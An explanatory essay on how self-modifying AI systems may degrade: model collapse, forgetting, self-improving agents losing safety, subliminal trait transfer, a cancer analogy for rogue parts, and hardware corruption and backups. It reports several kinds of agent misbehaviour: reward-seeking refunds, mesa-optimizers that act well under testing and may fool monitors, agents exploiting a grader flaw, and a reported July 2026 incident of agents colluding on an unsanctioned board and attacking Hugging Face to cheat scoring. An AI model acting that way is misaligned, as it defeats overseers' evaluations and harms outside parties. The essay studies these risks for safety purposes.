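For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, they could compare the two policies exactly. After n generations the expected test error is

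replacing: c × n

accumulating: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which is always below c × π²/6

The constant c depends on the noise, the number of input variables and the number of data points added each time. After 100 generations, replacing the data gives an error of 100c, while accumulating it gives about 1.63c. When data accumulates, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise shifts the fit 1/i as much as it would under replacement and adds c/i² to the squared error.

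A model can get worse even if its error stays bounded. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with images of faces, the error kept rising slowly when data accumulated, and the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating large amounts of synthetic data produces a worse final model than training on real data alone.

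Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. When an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, one group called this collapse and another cited the plateau as evidence against it. Schaeffer and colleagues take the risk of losing rare cases seriously, but argue that developers can readily avoid the catastrophic forms of collapse because in practice they keep their old data.

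Work from 2025 and 2026 has partly answered when models trained on their own output collapse. In the standard mathematical models, collapse occurs if each generation trains only on a fixed-size sample of its predecessor's output. Accumulating data across generations usually prevents this, but *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some badly behaved models collapse severely even then. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) derives a condition, for normal distributions with accumulated data, on how much of each new batch can be synthetic while the estimates still converge on the truth. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) found, in simulations with a different simple model, that repeated training improved on the first estimate when the samples grew fast enough.

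*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a more pessimistic result. In a regression setting, if as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, enlarging the dataset can eventually stop improving the model. This is compatible with the other findings, because error can stay bounded over the generations and still not fall as data are added.

Checking the synthetic data also helps. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), experiments have shown that a verified subset can be much better training material than unverified output, and sometimes better than the full set of human-written data. Running a program or checking a proof adds information that did not come from the model.

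An advanced AI's risk of model collapse depends on whether it keeps learning from something other than itself. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on introspection, point out that collapse would affect even a system with a perfect model of its own workings. A system with telescopes and laboratories would have a constant supply of new data about physics. But if it stopped consulting people, it would get no new data about what they want, so its picture of human preferences might be more prone to collapse than its understanding of physics.

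### Forgetting after self-edits

A model can also lose old knowledge when it adds new knowledge to the same weights, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a system that shows both the benefit of self-training and this forgetting. SEAL reads a passage, writes notes on some of its implications, and trains on the passage and the notes. Reinforcement learning then favours the kinds of notes that most improve the updated model's answers.

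The method worked well for single passages. Without access to the passage, the original model answered 32.7% of questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to 33.5%. Adding notes the model wrote before reinforcement learning raised it to 39.7%, and using SEAL's notes instead raised it to 47.0%. Notes from the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%.

Zweiger and colleagues then gave the model a stream of passages, let it edit itself after each one, and retested it on the earlier passages. Its accuracy on them declined gradually as the edits accumulated, but did not collapse completely. The training did not discourage this decline, because the reward depended only on questions about the new passage. *STABLE* (2025) proposes a gate that tests each edit for forgetting before accepting it.

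Such a gate requires a list of old abilities to test, and full retesting takes more computation as edits accumulate. If every edit adds a small test and the system repeats all previous tests after each edit, 1,000 edits require about half a million test runs. Running only a sample of old tests takes less computation but may miss the loss of a narrow ability.

### Agents that become less safe as they improve

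A model can also forget its safety training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise without an attacker as an agent improves itself. They tested changes to the agent's model weights, memory, tools, and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

| Route | How the agent changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It trained on tasks or environments it had generated itself | Safety scores fell in every model tested |
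| Memory | It stored strategies from three rounds of coding work | Refusals of requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | It wrote tools and reused them in riskier tasks | On average, 65.5% of the later tasks involved unsafe conduct |
| Workflow | An automatic search rearranged its steps to raise a coding score | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

Models became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, even though the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues repeated one training run for 200 steps, tested the model every ten steps, and found that its safety trended gradually downward. Another agent, which operates a computer, avoided phishing sites before it trained itself but clicked on them afterwards.

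Memory could change behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60. In a separate test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 case histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the shortcut against someone's interests in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memories. The researchers designed these histories to tempt the models, so the figure does not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

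The workflow result is the most instructive because the new workflow looked harmless. The search had selected it for its coding score alone. The workflow generated three answers, then combined them or chose among them. When the request was for malicious software, the final step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous.

The tool figures come from 25 cases in which a tool written for an innocent task was used for a security-sensitive one, such as unpacking an archive with a maliciously crafted file path. Rates for the eight models ranged from 56% to 76%. These rates show that the agents were careless, but without an earlier measurement they don't show whether the agents had become more careless.

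Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Further safety training raised one self-trained model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original score. Memory damage is easy to undo, because deleting the stored strategies restores the original agent, but restoring safety training lost from the weights requires a saved copy of the earlier model. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

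### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering the training data can fail as a safeguard. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data with no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated part of the study. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then filtered the output and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the answers. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher that had not been given this instruction.

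The students often came to prefer their teacher's animal. The effect was stronger for politicians. With Alibaba's Qwen model, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher favored him did so in about 78%. A simple statistical classifier could hardly distinguish numbers from a teacher that favored pandas from ordinary ones. But the effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral, and for a few animals it was reversed.

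In the original study, models also transmitted misalignment, a more worrying trait than a preference for an animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the preference experiments are limited because a student that keeps mentioning owls may have acquired only the concept of owls and no liking for them.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, but not when they started from independent random weights. Their mathematical explanation is that when the two start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's output on any subject moves the student's weights in a similar direction to the teacher's. The student can then also imitate the teacher on subjects that are not in the training data.

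Later work shows that a shared base makes transfer much stronger but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small models. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any control, and among these the median rise in the animal's probability was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% had a stronger preference than any control, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by training all of a model's weights. This is evidence against the claim in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect comes from LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on to the model.

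A self-modifying AI that trains a copy of itself on its own output would meet the condition for strong transfer. If one version acquired an unwanted trait, its successors could inherit it from data that looked clean. These experiments start with a deliberately introduced trait and do not show whether it would grow, fade or stay the same over many generations.

### Visible and invisible degradation

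Some degradation shows up in ordinary performance. People will notice if a model answers questions about church towers with lists of jackrabbits, and its developers can stop using it. Other degradation occurs while ordinary performance stays the same or even improves, as when the workflow search raised a coding score while refusals fell.

Some tests can miss this decline. Shumailov and colleagues detected it because they tested every generation on real text. A system that tested each generation on its predecessor's output might record rising scores, since narrow and repetitive data are easier to predict. An average score can also hide the loss of rare cases. If one test question in 1,000 concerns an unusual emergency, and a model goes from answering 90% of such questions correctly to answering none, its overall score falls by 0.09 percentage points, which is well within the noise of most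 tests.

Safety tests can catch a drop in refusals if developers run them after every change and reject any change that fails. Hidden traits are harder to catch because the tester has to know what to ask. Van der Weijden and colleagues warn that tests that cover only the task itself could miss such traits. In their animal trials, however, the share of Qwen's answers that simply named an animal as requested fell from about 99% to about 50% after the transfer, so a broader test might have raised suspicion without anyone asking about the trait.

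Developers could look for unexpected changes by keeping an old version of the model and comparing its answers with the new version's over a wide range of questions. They wouldn't need a list of possible faults, but they would have to decide which differences matter, and a successor meant to be better will differ in many ways. The comparison would also miss any fault the new version inherited from the old one.

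## Cancer as a model for faults that spread inside an AI

Subliminal learning can pass an unwanted trait from one model to its successor. A fault could also spread from part to part within a running system while most of the system still works. Cancer is the best-understood natural example of this, and it resembles the self-replicating units that Turchin and Denkenberger think might arise inside an AI. How far the comparison holds depends on whether the parts of an AI meet the conditions that allow cancer to develop and spread.

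### Selection inside a body

A human body grows from one fertilised cell, so almost all its cells start with the same DNA. Cells make errors when they copy that DNA to divide, and damage between divisions adds more changes. A cell passes these changes on to its descendants. Most changes have no effect or harm the cell, but a few let it divide faster, ignore signals to stop, or survive when it should die. Its descendants then take a growing share of the available space and nutrients. This is natural selection among cells. *Cancer Across Domestic Animals* (2026), a veterinary review, mentions that cancer cells can outcompete normal ones in replication, survival and resource use.

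A small but lasting advantage can be enough for one cell's descendants to spread through a tissue. Suppose that one cell in a million carries a change that gives it 1% more surviving descendants per round of division than its neighbours, in a tissue that stays the same size. If chance does not wipe out its descendants early on, they will make up half the tissue after about 1,400 rounds. Later consequences do not affect this kind of selection, so it favours faster growth even when the growth will kill the body and the tumour with it.

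### Why cancer usually comes late

A single change is rarely enough to cause cancer. Armitage and Doll (1954), in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, inferred this from death rates in England and Wales. For cancers of the stomach, colon, rectum, pancreas and (in men) oesophagus, the death rate between the ages of 25 and 74 rose with roughly the sixth power of age (the fitted powers ranged from 4.97 to 6.48).

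A simple model produces this pattern. Suppose that a cell becomes cancerous after k changes in a fixed order, and that change number j happens to a cell at a small constant rate pⱼ per year. By age t, the chance that a given cell has undergone change j is about pⱼ × t. For a cancer to start now, k − 1 changes must already have happened, and the last one must happen now. With N cells, the incidence, or number of new cancers per person per year, is approximately

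I(t) = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ × tᵏ⁻¹ / (k − 1)!

The formula divides by (k − 1)! = 1 × 2 × … × (k − 1) because only one order of the earlier changes counts. Incidence rises as age to the power k − 1, so a sixth power suggests seven changes.

For example, with 10 billion cells, seven changes, and a rate of one in 1,000 per year for each change, the model gives about 2.6 new cancers a year per 100,000 people at age 35 and about 163 at age 70. Doubling the age multiplies the incidence by 2⁶, or 64. Halving the number of cells would halve the incidence, but halving all seven rates would divide it by 128.

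The earlier calculation for repeated self-modification assumed that one fault is enough to be fatal, so the risk began to build with the first change. If a cancer instead requires seven faults to combine, less than 1% of the cancers expected by age 70 occur before age 35. If an AI system also fails only when several faults combine, a long record without failures is weak evidence that it is safe.

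The timing of a fault also matters. In the seven-change model, a brief exposure that causes the first change has 3,125 times as much effect on incidence at age 60 if it happens at age 10 rather than at age 50. The earlier exposure leaves five times as long for the other six changes, and the effect grows with the fifth power of that time because five of them must occur before the last. By the same logic, a fault in an early version of an AI would be more dangerous than an identical fault in a late one, provided that later versions inherit it.

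Armitage and Doll warn that their data do not prove there are seven stages, because fewer would fit if at least one of the rates rises with age. Cancers of the lung, breast and several other organs did not follow the sixth-power rule, which Armitage and Doll attribute to smoking habits and hormones that change the rates over time. Strokes and stomach ulcers also become much more common with age, and presumably have different causes.

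### The body's defences

Cells repair much of their damaged DNA, using different pathways for different kinds of damage. *Cellular Senescence and Aging* (2026) explains that cells with more damage than they can repair may stop dividing permanently, a state called senescence. A badly damaged cell can also destroy itself, which is called apoptosis. The gene TP53 is central to both responses. The immune system kills some of the abnormal cells that remain. A cancer needs several changes partly because it has to get past several of these safeguards.

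Each cell keeps its instructions for repair and self-destruction in the same DNA that mutations alter, so a mutation can disable the defence against further mutations. Lenat addressed a similar weakness in Eurisko by adding protected code. A cell has no equivalent, so other cells have to deal with it if its own safeguards fail.

### Why whales are not full of tumours

An animal with more cells has more places for a cancer to start, and a longer life gives the necessary changes more time to accumulate. Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, summarises the expected risk as

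K ≈ D × t⁶

where D is a species' maximum body size and t its maximum lifespan. The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out in the 1970s that this kind of scaling fails between species. In his example, humans have 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live 30 times as long. The formula then predicts about 700 billion times as much risk, yet people do not get vastly more cancer than mice. This mismatch is known as Peto's paradox, and the usual explanation is that large, long-lived animals have evolved better defences.

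Elephants are the standard example. *Chromosome‐level Asian elephant genome assembly and comparative genomics of long‐lived mammals* cites estimates that cancer kills about 5% of elephants and 11–25% of people. *TP53 copy number expansion* (2016) reports that elephants have 20 copies of TP53, that the extra copies appeared as their ancestors grew large, and that some make elephant cells more sensitive to DNA damage. According to *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria*, damaged elephant cells destroy themselves significantly more often than damaged human cells.

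It is less clear that elephants' extra copies of TP53 evolved as a defence. Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, found that 14 of the 19 extra copies are now less than a quarter of the original gene's length, and that random accumulation could explain their number. Elephant cells may also have other protection. *Enhanced sensitivity, robust p21 activation, and sustained DNA repair responses* (2025) suggests that they are good at pausing division while they repair their DNA. Paniagua and Joyce (2026), in *Insights into a long life without cancer*, explain that bowhead whales also seem to depend heavily on repair.

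The paradox is now in dispute. In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) analysed 263 species of amphibians, birds, mammals and reptiles and found that larger species have more cancer. They also found that birds and mammals whose ancestors changed size quickly have less cancer than their size would suggest. The Asian elephant has about as much as they would expect in an animal a tenth of its size. In *Paradoxical indeed*, Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) reply that Peto claimed only that cancer does not rise in proportion to the number of cells, which is compatible with a modest increase. They also argue that a fast change in size could leave a species with poor defences until better ones evolve.

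Lynch concludes that the paradox is false in the strict sense, but that large animals still get less cancer than their size would predict. The studies disagree partly because they use different statistical methods, and their data come mostly from zoos and cover only about 1.3% of vertebrate species. The weaker claim is the relevant one for a growing AI. A system with a thousand times as many parts need not have a thousand times as many rogue parts if each part becomes safer as the system grows, but nothing guarantees that each part will.

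### What a software cancer would need

An AI would have a real equivalent of cancer only if three conditions held. First, some of its parts would have to copy themselves, since otherwise a rogue part would remain a single part. Second, the copies would have to differ and pass on their differences, or no new kind of part could emerge and spread. Third, resources such as computing time, memory or energy would have to flow to the parts that copy themselves best. If something outside the parts fixed how much each kind received, better copiers would gain nothing. Eurisko's self-crediting rule was a corrupt part rather than a cancer, because it gained a high score but did not multiply.

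The ecologist Thomas Ray showed in 1991 that software can meet all three conditions. His system, Tierra, was a simulated computer whose memory he seeded with a program 80 instructions long that did nothing but copy itself. The machine occasionally altered an instruction at random, and when memory filled up, it removed old and error-prone programs. Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. Because they were shorter, they could make copies faster. These parasites could not reproduce without hosts, so they became rarer when hosts did. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and others evolved ways to make parasites use their computing time to copy the host.

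The parasites spread because the conditions favoured them, even though nobody had designed them and they had no goals. But Ray had written the first self-copying program himself and had deliberately made the machine unreliable, so Tierra is not evidence that these conditions would arise by accident in an ordinary AI system. Tierra was also more like an ecosystem than a body, because its programs had no common task. The parasites harmed their hosts, but there was no larger purpose for them to ruin.

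Different parts of an AI meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Part | Copies itself? | Copies differ and pass it on? | Better copiers gain resources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent started for one task | Only if it may start other subagents | Yes, if it writes their instructions | Only if it can claim more computing time |
| Stored memory | No, but agents may copy it | Yes, if agents rewrite it as they share it | Yes, if agents reuse whatever seems to work |
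| Agent with its own memory | Only if it can launch agents | Yes, if new agents start from its memory | Yes, if the system runs more copies of successful agents |
| Robot that builds robots | Yes | Yes, if its design or learned behaviour can change | Yes, if it controls its own materials |

Stored memories may be the most realistic case at present, even though they cannot copy themselves. If many agents shared a memory and kept whatever earned good ratings, entries like the rewarded refund in Shao and colleagues' customer-service simulation could spread among them. They would spread more like a rumour than like dividing cells, but selection would still operate.

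### Parts with goals of their own

A part can also work against the whole without multiplying. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem "subsystem alignment" when the aim is to prevent it. They give several reasons why a designer might end up with conflicting parts, one of which is that a hard task has to be split into smaller ones. An agent that builds houses may start a subagent to build stairs, and the subagent should care about stairs only as parts of houses. But splitting the task would save no work if the subagent had to understand everything about houses, so it gets only a partial goal. It may then learn to convince the rest of the system that the stairs are good instead of building good stairs.

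Conflict can also come from search. Developers often solve a problem by searching through many possible programs for one that scores well, which is roughly what machine learning does. The search may find a program that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Alignment researchers call such a program a mesa-optimizer. Its objective only has to produce good results on the cases the search checks, so it can differ from what the developers wanted. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things.

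A capable mesa-optimizer might realise that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate how little testing can prove about a program nobody can read by imagining a search for a program that only ever prints 1. Some programs of a given length print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be certain that an unread program is safe, a tester would have to watch it for longer than the longest such delay, which grows with program length faster than any computable function. This worst case does not apply when people can read the code or prove something about it, but it helps explain why a system should not rely on observation alone to judge its own parts safe.

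They also warn against designs that are safe only while the parts are about equally capable. Suppose one part of an agent forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to judge its own performance. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, fooling the first may become easier than doing its job. An internal monitor could fail for the same reason if the parts it watches improve faster than it does.

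Subsystem alignment is therefore a broader problem than cancer. A cancer cell does not plan and is dangerous because its descendants multiply, whereas a single mesa-optimizer could do great harm. If it could also launch copies of itself and obtain computing time for them, it might deliberately create the conditions for cancer, although no experiment described here has shown one doing so.

### Is "thought cancer" inevitable?

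According to a stronger version of the analogy, any large group of autonomous AI agents will eventually develop "thought cancer". In the example given, humanoid robots build data centres, power stations and more robots. Sooner or later, one robot's goals change in a way that the system's monitoring cannot detect. The cause might be unfamiliar input, a corrupted design file, a train of thought that runs too long without a reset, or an outside attack. If the robot can build others like itself, its descendants take more and more of the group's resources. The argument is that the immune system has not eliminated cancer in hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so no AI system will eliminate thought cancer either.

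*Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences* (2025) notes that biologists have observed cancer in all but a few lineages of multicellular organisms. But a disease can occur in almost every lineage without killing most individuals, and most people die of something other than cancer. Cancer rates also differ widely between species, which shows that they depend on the species' defences.

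As with repeated self-modification, failure is inevitable only if the risk does not shrink fast enough. Even a constant risk of one in a million a year would add up to about 0.01% over a century, so failure could come too far in the future for people to need to plan for it. The argument also assumes that agents can reproduce without permission. If a separate process launched every agent from a verified copy and set its resources, an agent with altered goals could do damage but could not multiply unless it gained control of that process. Regular resets would limit how long a bad train of thought could run.

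People avoid many cancers by dying of other causes first, but a singleton might be meant to last for millions of years, which would leave far more time for a cancer-like failure to develop. If such a failure required several faults, and each occurred at a constant rate, the annual risk would rise steeply with age, so the defences would have to improve at least as fast. Nobody has shown that the failure is inevitable, but designers have good reason to avoid agents that combine the ability to build other agents, the ability to obtain their own resources and long periods without inspection.

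### Exact copies and changing memories

The main objection to the comparison is that computers copy much more accurately than cells do, and selection cannot act on copies that never vary. A program can make a million copies of a file without altering any of them, and a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents, will reveal almost any accidental change. Tumour cells are hard to detect because they closely resemble healthy ones, but a computer can find a one-letter difference as easily as a large one. An AI could compare each subagent's code with a trusted original every hour and replace any that differed.

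This reply is strong for code but much weaker for an agent's memories and messages, which have to change for the agent to learn. A checksum can show that an agent's memory has changed since yesterday, but not whether the agent learned a useful fact or a bad habit. Two agents with identical code can behave very differently after a week of different experiences.

In *Import AI 472*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Clark describes an experiment that shows how much identical agents can differ. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematics problems. All ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and were told not to cheat. They could message each other and read every accepted solution in a shared library. After the group had correctly solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, agents had used the flaw to get the remaining 34 marked as solved.

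Nine per cent of the agents exploited the flaw readily, 5% did so after some hesitation, and 24% refused and objected. The other 62% never noticed, because the problems ran out so fast. The trick spread without any change to the agents' code, and the rules favoured it, since a solved problem left the pool and honest agents lost their work on it. The objectors posted warnings and filed reports, but nobody was monitoring the reports as they came in, and the agents could not remove a false proof.

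Here a trick multiplied while the number of agents stayed at 100. Designers could also have slowed its spread, for example by having a separate checker examine each new solution before it was shared. Any such filter has to judge the meaning of what agents share, which is much harder than checking that a file is intact.

### The July 2026 incident

A larger case occurred outside a planned study of group behaviour in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents came to share an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on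 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the evaluation scored them.

The behaviour quickly spread to more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat the scoring and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

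Behaviour spread among these agents, but without cancer's central feature, self-replication. OpenAI launched the agents, and the number on the board grew as it started new batches. An agent that recruited others gained collaborators but did not produce new agents. Activity fell sharply after many of the runs ended on July 12, whereas a cancer's cells would have kept dividing. A cancer cell also gains at the expense of its neighbours, while these agents cooperated closely against OpenAI's wishes, and some took risks that could make them fail their own tasks in order to get information for the group.

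The incident does reveal a problem for defences modelled on the immune system. If such a defence looked for rogue parts by finding those that behave differently from the rest, it would flag the agents that stayed out once more than nine in ten had joined in. A monitor needs a standard that does not depend on what most of the group is doing, and a channel that the group cannot influence.

METR's evidence is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable, and lacked data on a small part of the agents' activity. Clark reports a milder episode from June, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted about 18,000 messages on a German wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The posts nearly stopped the day after OpenAI found out. In both cases, the agents depended on runs that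 people could end.

### One organism or many

Life has survived cancer for hundreds of millions of years partly because it consists of many separate organisms, so its survival may not mean that a single advanced AI could survive its own equivalent. A tumour almost always dies with its host, while the host's relatives go on living and reproducing. (A few cancers do spread between animals, such as a facial tumour that has killed large numbers of Tasmanian devils.) This separation also helps explain why animals have good defences against cancer. Those with poor defences were more likely to die before they had many offspring, so better defences spread over many generations.

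A singleton is one organism in this sense. If a runaway part took over, no relative would carry on the singleton's goals, and nothing outside it would be strong enough to remove that part. Natural selection would not have refined the singleton's defences over millions of generations. The survival of animals is therefore poor evidence that a singleton would survive, though it also doesn't show that a singleton would develop cancer in the first place.

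Unlike an animal, a singleton could design its defences instead of waiting for them to evolve, and it could test them by releasing rogue programs into isolated copies of itself. It could also imitate a population by dividing itself into compartments with little contact, so that a fault in one would spread slowly to the others.

Compartments protect against a shared fault only if they differ. Clark discusses a proposal from the research organisation Forethought to send a "nightwatchman" superintelligence with every probe that leaves the solar system, to enforce a few basic rules wherever people settle. If the nightwatchmen were all the same, they would share any weakness and could fail together, even light years apart. Different designs would reduce that risk but make it harder to ensure that they all kept to the same goals.

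## Backups, error correction and the dispute over long-run decay

Backups protect a system well against accidents that damage one copy at a time, but they do little against a fault that every copy shares, such as a weakness in Forethought's identical nightwatchmen. How long an AI singleton could last therefore depends heavily on how much of its risk comes from shared faults.

### Chips that silently give wrong answers

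Some defective computer chips return a wrong result without any error signal, and the program carries on with it. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Programmers usually assume that a chip either works correctly or fails obviously, for example by crashing the program. Facebook, now Meta, began investigating silent data corruption in 2018, and *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that the company had identified hundreds of affected processors.

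Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 per million chips in Google's data centres silently corrupt data. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and newer generations were not clearly better. The true rates are probably higher, because tests miss some defective chips. In Google's tests, the median affected processor gave a wrong output about once every 1,200 hours of checking. Meta (2025) likewise reports about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about.

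Large training runs use so many chips that they encounter such faults regularly. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated that an event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) during 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days.

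Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure. The incidents all came from lasting defects that recurred on the same GPUs, so removing those GPUs helped. The number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the monitoring period to five in the second.

Testing chips before use misses many faults. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's cluster. Only 25% of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year after it. Standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, partly because a fault may appear only with certain operations and certain numbers. When the researchers reran the work that had exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others only about once in 100 million attempts. The error rate usually rose as a defective GPU aged.

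A wrong number can also do more damage than it first seems to. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted calculations while training two small language models. Some faults made the training error jump, but later training mostly repaired the damage. Faults in the "queries" and "keys", the numbers that determine which parts of a text the model attends to, hardly changed the error at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. An engineer who watched only for sudden jumps would miss these faults. The experiment injected faults far more often than ordinary hardware produces them, so it shows how damage can persist but doesn't measure how much of it a normal training run suffers.

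### Correcting errors by majority vote

Error correction stores or computes information with enough redundancy to detect and repair mistakes. The simplest method is to keep three copies of each bit and use the value that most of them have. Suppose that each copy is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if two or three copies are wrong, which has probability

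3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³

If q is one in 1,000, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, that falls to about one in 100 million.

The system also has to correct the copies that disagree with the majority regularly, or errors will accumulate until the majority is wrong. Suppose each stored bit has a one in 100 billion chance of flipping per day, and the system resets every group of copies to its majority value once a day. The table shows what would happen to a petabyte of data, about eight million billion bits, over a billion years.

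| Copies of each bit | Expected number of wrong bits after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | About half of them |
| 3 | About 900,000 |
| 5 | About 0.00003 |

With five copies, the chance of even one mistake is about 0.003%, assuming that bits flip independently and that somebody replaces worn-out equipment for a billion years. Five copies of everything would be expensive, but a system could reserve this protection for its most important files. Turchin and Denkenberger's example of a decaying atom that flips a bit in the goal description is therefore one of the easier problems to solve.

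Voting works for calculations too. The system breaks a job into parts, runs each part on several chips, and passes on the most common answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, cite work going back to von Neumann which shows that keeping the overall error rate constant in a job with w operations requires redundancy per operation proportional to log(w). Squaring the number of operations therefore only doubles the redundancy that each one needs.

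Operators rarely go that far. Mitra and colleagues point out that running everything two or three times uses a great deal of energy, time and chip area. Lei and colleagues' system checks selected calculations and uses some that training already performs twice, so it slows training by only 0.86%. Xia and colleagues suggest repeating only the query and key calculations and using checks that need less computation elsewhere. When two results disagree, comparing them doesn't show which one is right.

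Where the second calculation runs also matters, because a defective chip may repeat its own mistake. Many of ByteDance's faulty GPUs failed so irregularly that a repeat on the same chip exposed them. One affected training in only one of 50 identical runs. But a chip that fails the same way every time would give the same wrong result twice. Zheng and colleagues therefore compare results across different GPUs, on the principle that no single GPU is sure to be reliable.

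### How many backups would last for ever?

Voting protects pieces of data. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, asked whether backups could also protect a whole entity, such as a mind, for ever. Suppose that each copy has a probability μ of being lost in each period, independently of the others, and that the survivors quickly replace any lost copies. The entity dies only if all its copies disappear in the same period. With N copies, the probability of that is μᴺ. If there are N(t) copies in period t, the chance of surviving for ever is

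P = (1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

Keeping a fixed number of copies can only delay the loss of all of them, because the probability of survival is multiplied by the same number below 1 in every period and so approaches zero. If each copy has a 1% chance of being lost per period, one copy has a 37% chance of surviving 100 periods. Three copies have the same chance of surviving a million periods, but a chance below 0.005% of surviving ten million.

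The result changes if the number of copies grows. As long as no single factor is zero, the product stays above zero exactly when the sum of the risks, μ^N(1) + μ^N(2) + μ^N(3) + …, is finite. Sandberg and Armstrong show that logarithmic growth can achieve this. Their formula, logₐ(t), gives zero copies in period 1, so a working example needs one extra:

N(t) = 1 + logₐ(t)

The risk in period t is then

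μ^N(t) = μ × μ^(logₐ t) = μ × t⁻ᵇ, where b = logₐ(1/μ)

The sum of t⁻ᵇ is finite if b is greater than 1. For example, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … (b = 2), which is the case for accumulating training data, has a finite sum, whereas 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … (b = 1) grows without limit. For b to exceed 1, a must be less than 1/μ. With a 1% loss rate, the entity therefore has to add a copy each time its age grows by some fixed factor below 100.

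Suppose that it adds one each time its age grows tenfold. Then b = 2, the risk in period t is 0.01/t², and a formula due to Euler gives the whole product:

P = (1 − 0.01/1²) × (1 − 0.01/2²) × (1 − 0.01/3²) × … = sin(0.1π)/(0.1π) ≈ 98%

The entity needs only seven copies after a million periods and ten after a billion. More than half of the total risk comes in the first period, when it has a single copy. The calculation allows fractional copies. With whole copies, the entity's chance of surviving forever is about 99% if it always rounds up and about 90% if it always rounds down.

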